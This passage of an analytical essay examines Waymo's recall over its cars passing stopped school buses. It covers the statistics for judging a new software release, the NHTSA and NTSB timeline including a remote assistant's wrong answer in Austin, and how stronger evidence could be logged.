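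The miles driven before the August release were therefore poor evidence of how the cars would behave around a school bus after it. Waymo had rolled out that release widely by mid-September and began replacing it on 5 November, about seven weeks later. Its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so they drove about 14 million miles on the new release. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound would be 21 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 18 times the human figure.

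Discarding all the miles driven before each update would be too strict, since the brakes and most of the code haven't changed. A company can argue that those miles still count for the parts an update doesn't affect. But it is hard to know which parts those are, because Waymo's problem appeared in a feature that the company doesn't report having changed.

Trying the release on a few cars first would probably not have exposed this fault. Waymo knows of 12 citations for it, all between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week across the whole fleet. A one-week trial on 5% of the cars would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation. Replaying recorded drives through the new software would have been a better test, but only if the recordings chosen included encounters with school buses.

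### Waymo's school-bus recall

NHTSA opened its first investigation after a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had stopped at a school bus and then driven around it, close to children who were getting off.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
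| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's handling of the fix shows the value of automated records. Because Waymo owns the cars and knows which software each one runs, it could identify every affected car and update them all within 18 days of the committee's decision. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners and waits for them to visit a garage. Waymo's records therefore strongly support the claim that every car had the fix by 17 November. Its monitoring had also picked up an event on 22 September for which nobody issued a citation.

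The NHTSA recall report also states that Waymo successfully validated the fix and that the fault had caused no collisions. It does not describe the validation tests.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin involving a car with no one in it. The car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

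The fix was supposed to stop the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of staying still, and it may have done so. But Waymo's description of the fix doesn't cover a person giving the car a wrong answer, so some cars could still pass school buses even if the fix works as designed on all of them. A safety case that listed only the software fault would have the same gap as the one that left out the kerb ramp. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

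NHTSA's query of 6 November covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and that the agency wants to find out why. A query is a set of questions, not a finding that the fix failed, though it could lead to another recall.

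Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened on 22 September, and few school buses run in the summer.

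The regulator's statement that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and about 50 weeks passed between then and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.6. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because, as Bot Mutiny points out, NHTSA has marked its total as confidential.

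The 19 violations documented by Austin's school district can't all have happened after the update, as Wilson (2026) claims in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. An NHTSA official was already asking Waymo about the 19 incidents on 24 November, only a week after the installation ended on 17 November, in an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district counted five violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the fix yet, because the installation was still under way.

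Waymo and NHTSA may also be judging the fix by different standards. When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It declined to suspend service in school districts (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). According to Wilson, Waymo also argues that the recall process doesn't suit software that improves continuously, while NHTSA expects a remedy to remove the risk. Waymo is right about speed, since its fix was on every car before it filed the recall. But a fall from 2.2 incidents a week to 0.6 would be a real improvement and still leave children at risk, so it matters that someone outside the company checks whether the defect is gone.

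Waymo could supply better evidence by logging every encounter with a stopped school bus, how it ended, and whether the software or a remote assistant made the decision. The rule for miles also applies to encounters, so after 3,000 in a row without an illegal pass, the true rate of illegal passes would probably be below one in 1,000.

The log alone wouldn't be enough, however. In the January incident, the assistant answered that there was no school bus with active signals. A program that searched Waymo's records for cars passing active school buses might have relied on that answer and found no violation. The bus in Austin had its own cameras, including some that film vehicles passing the stop arms, and the school district's footage doesn't depend on what Waymo's car detected or what its assistant reported.
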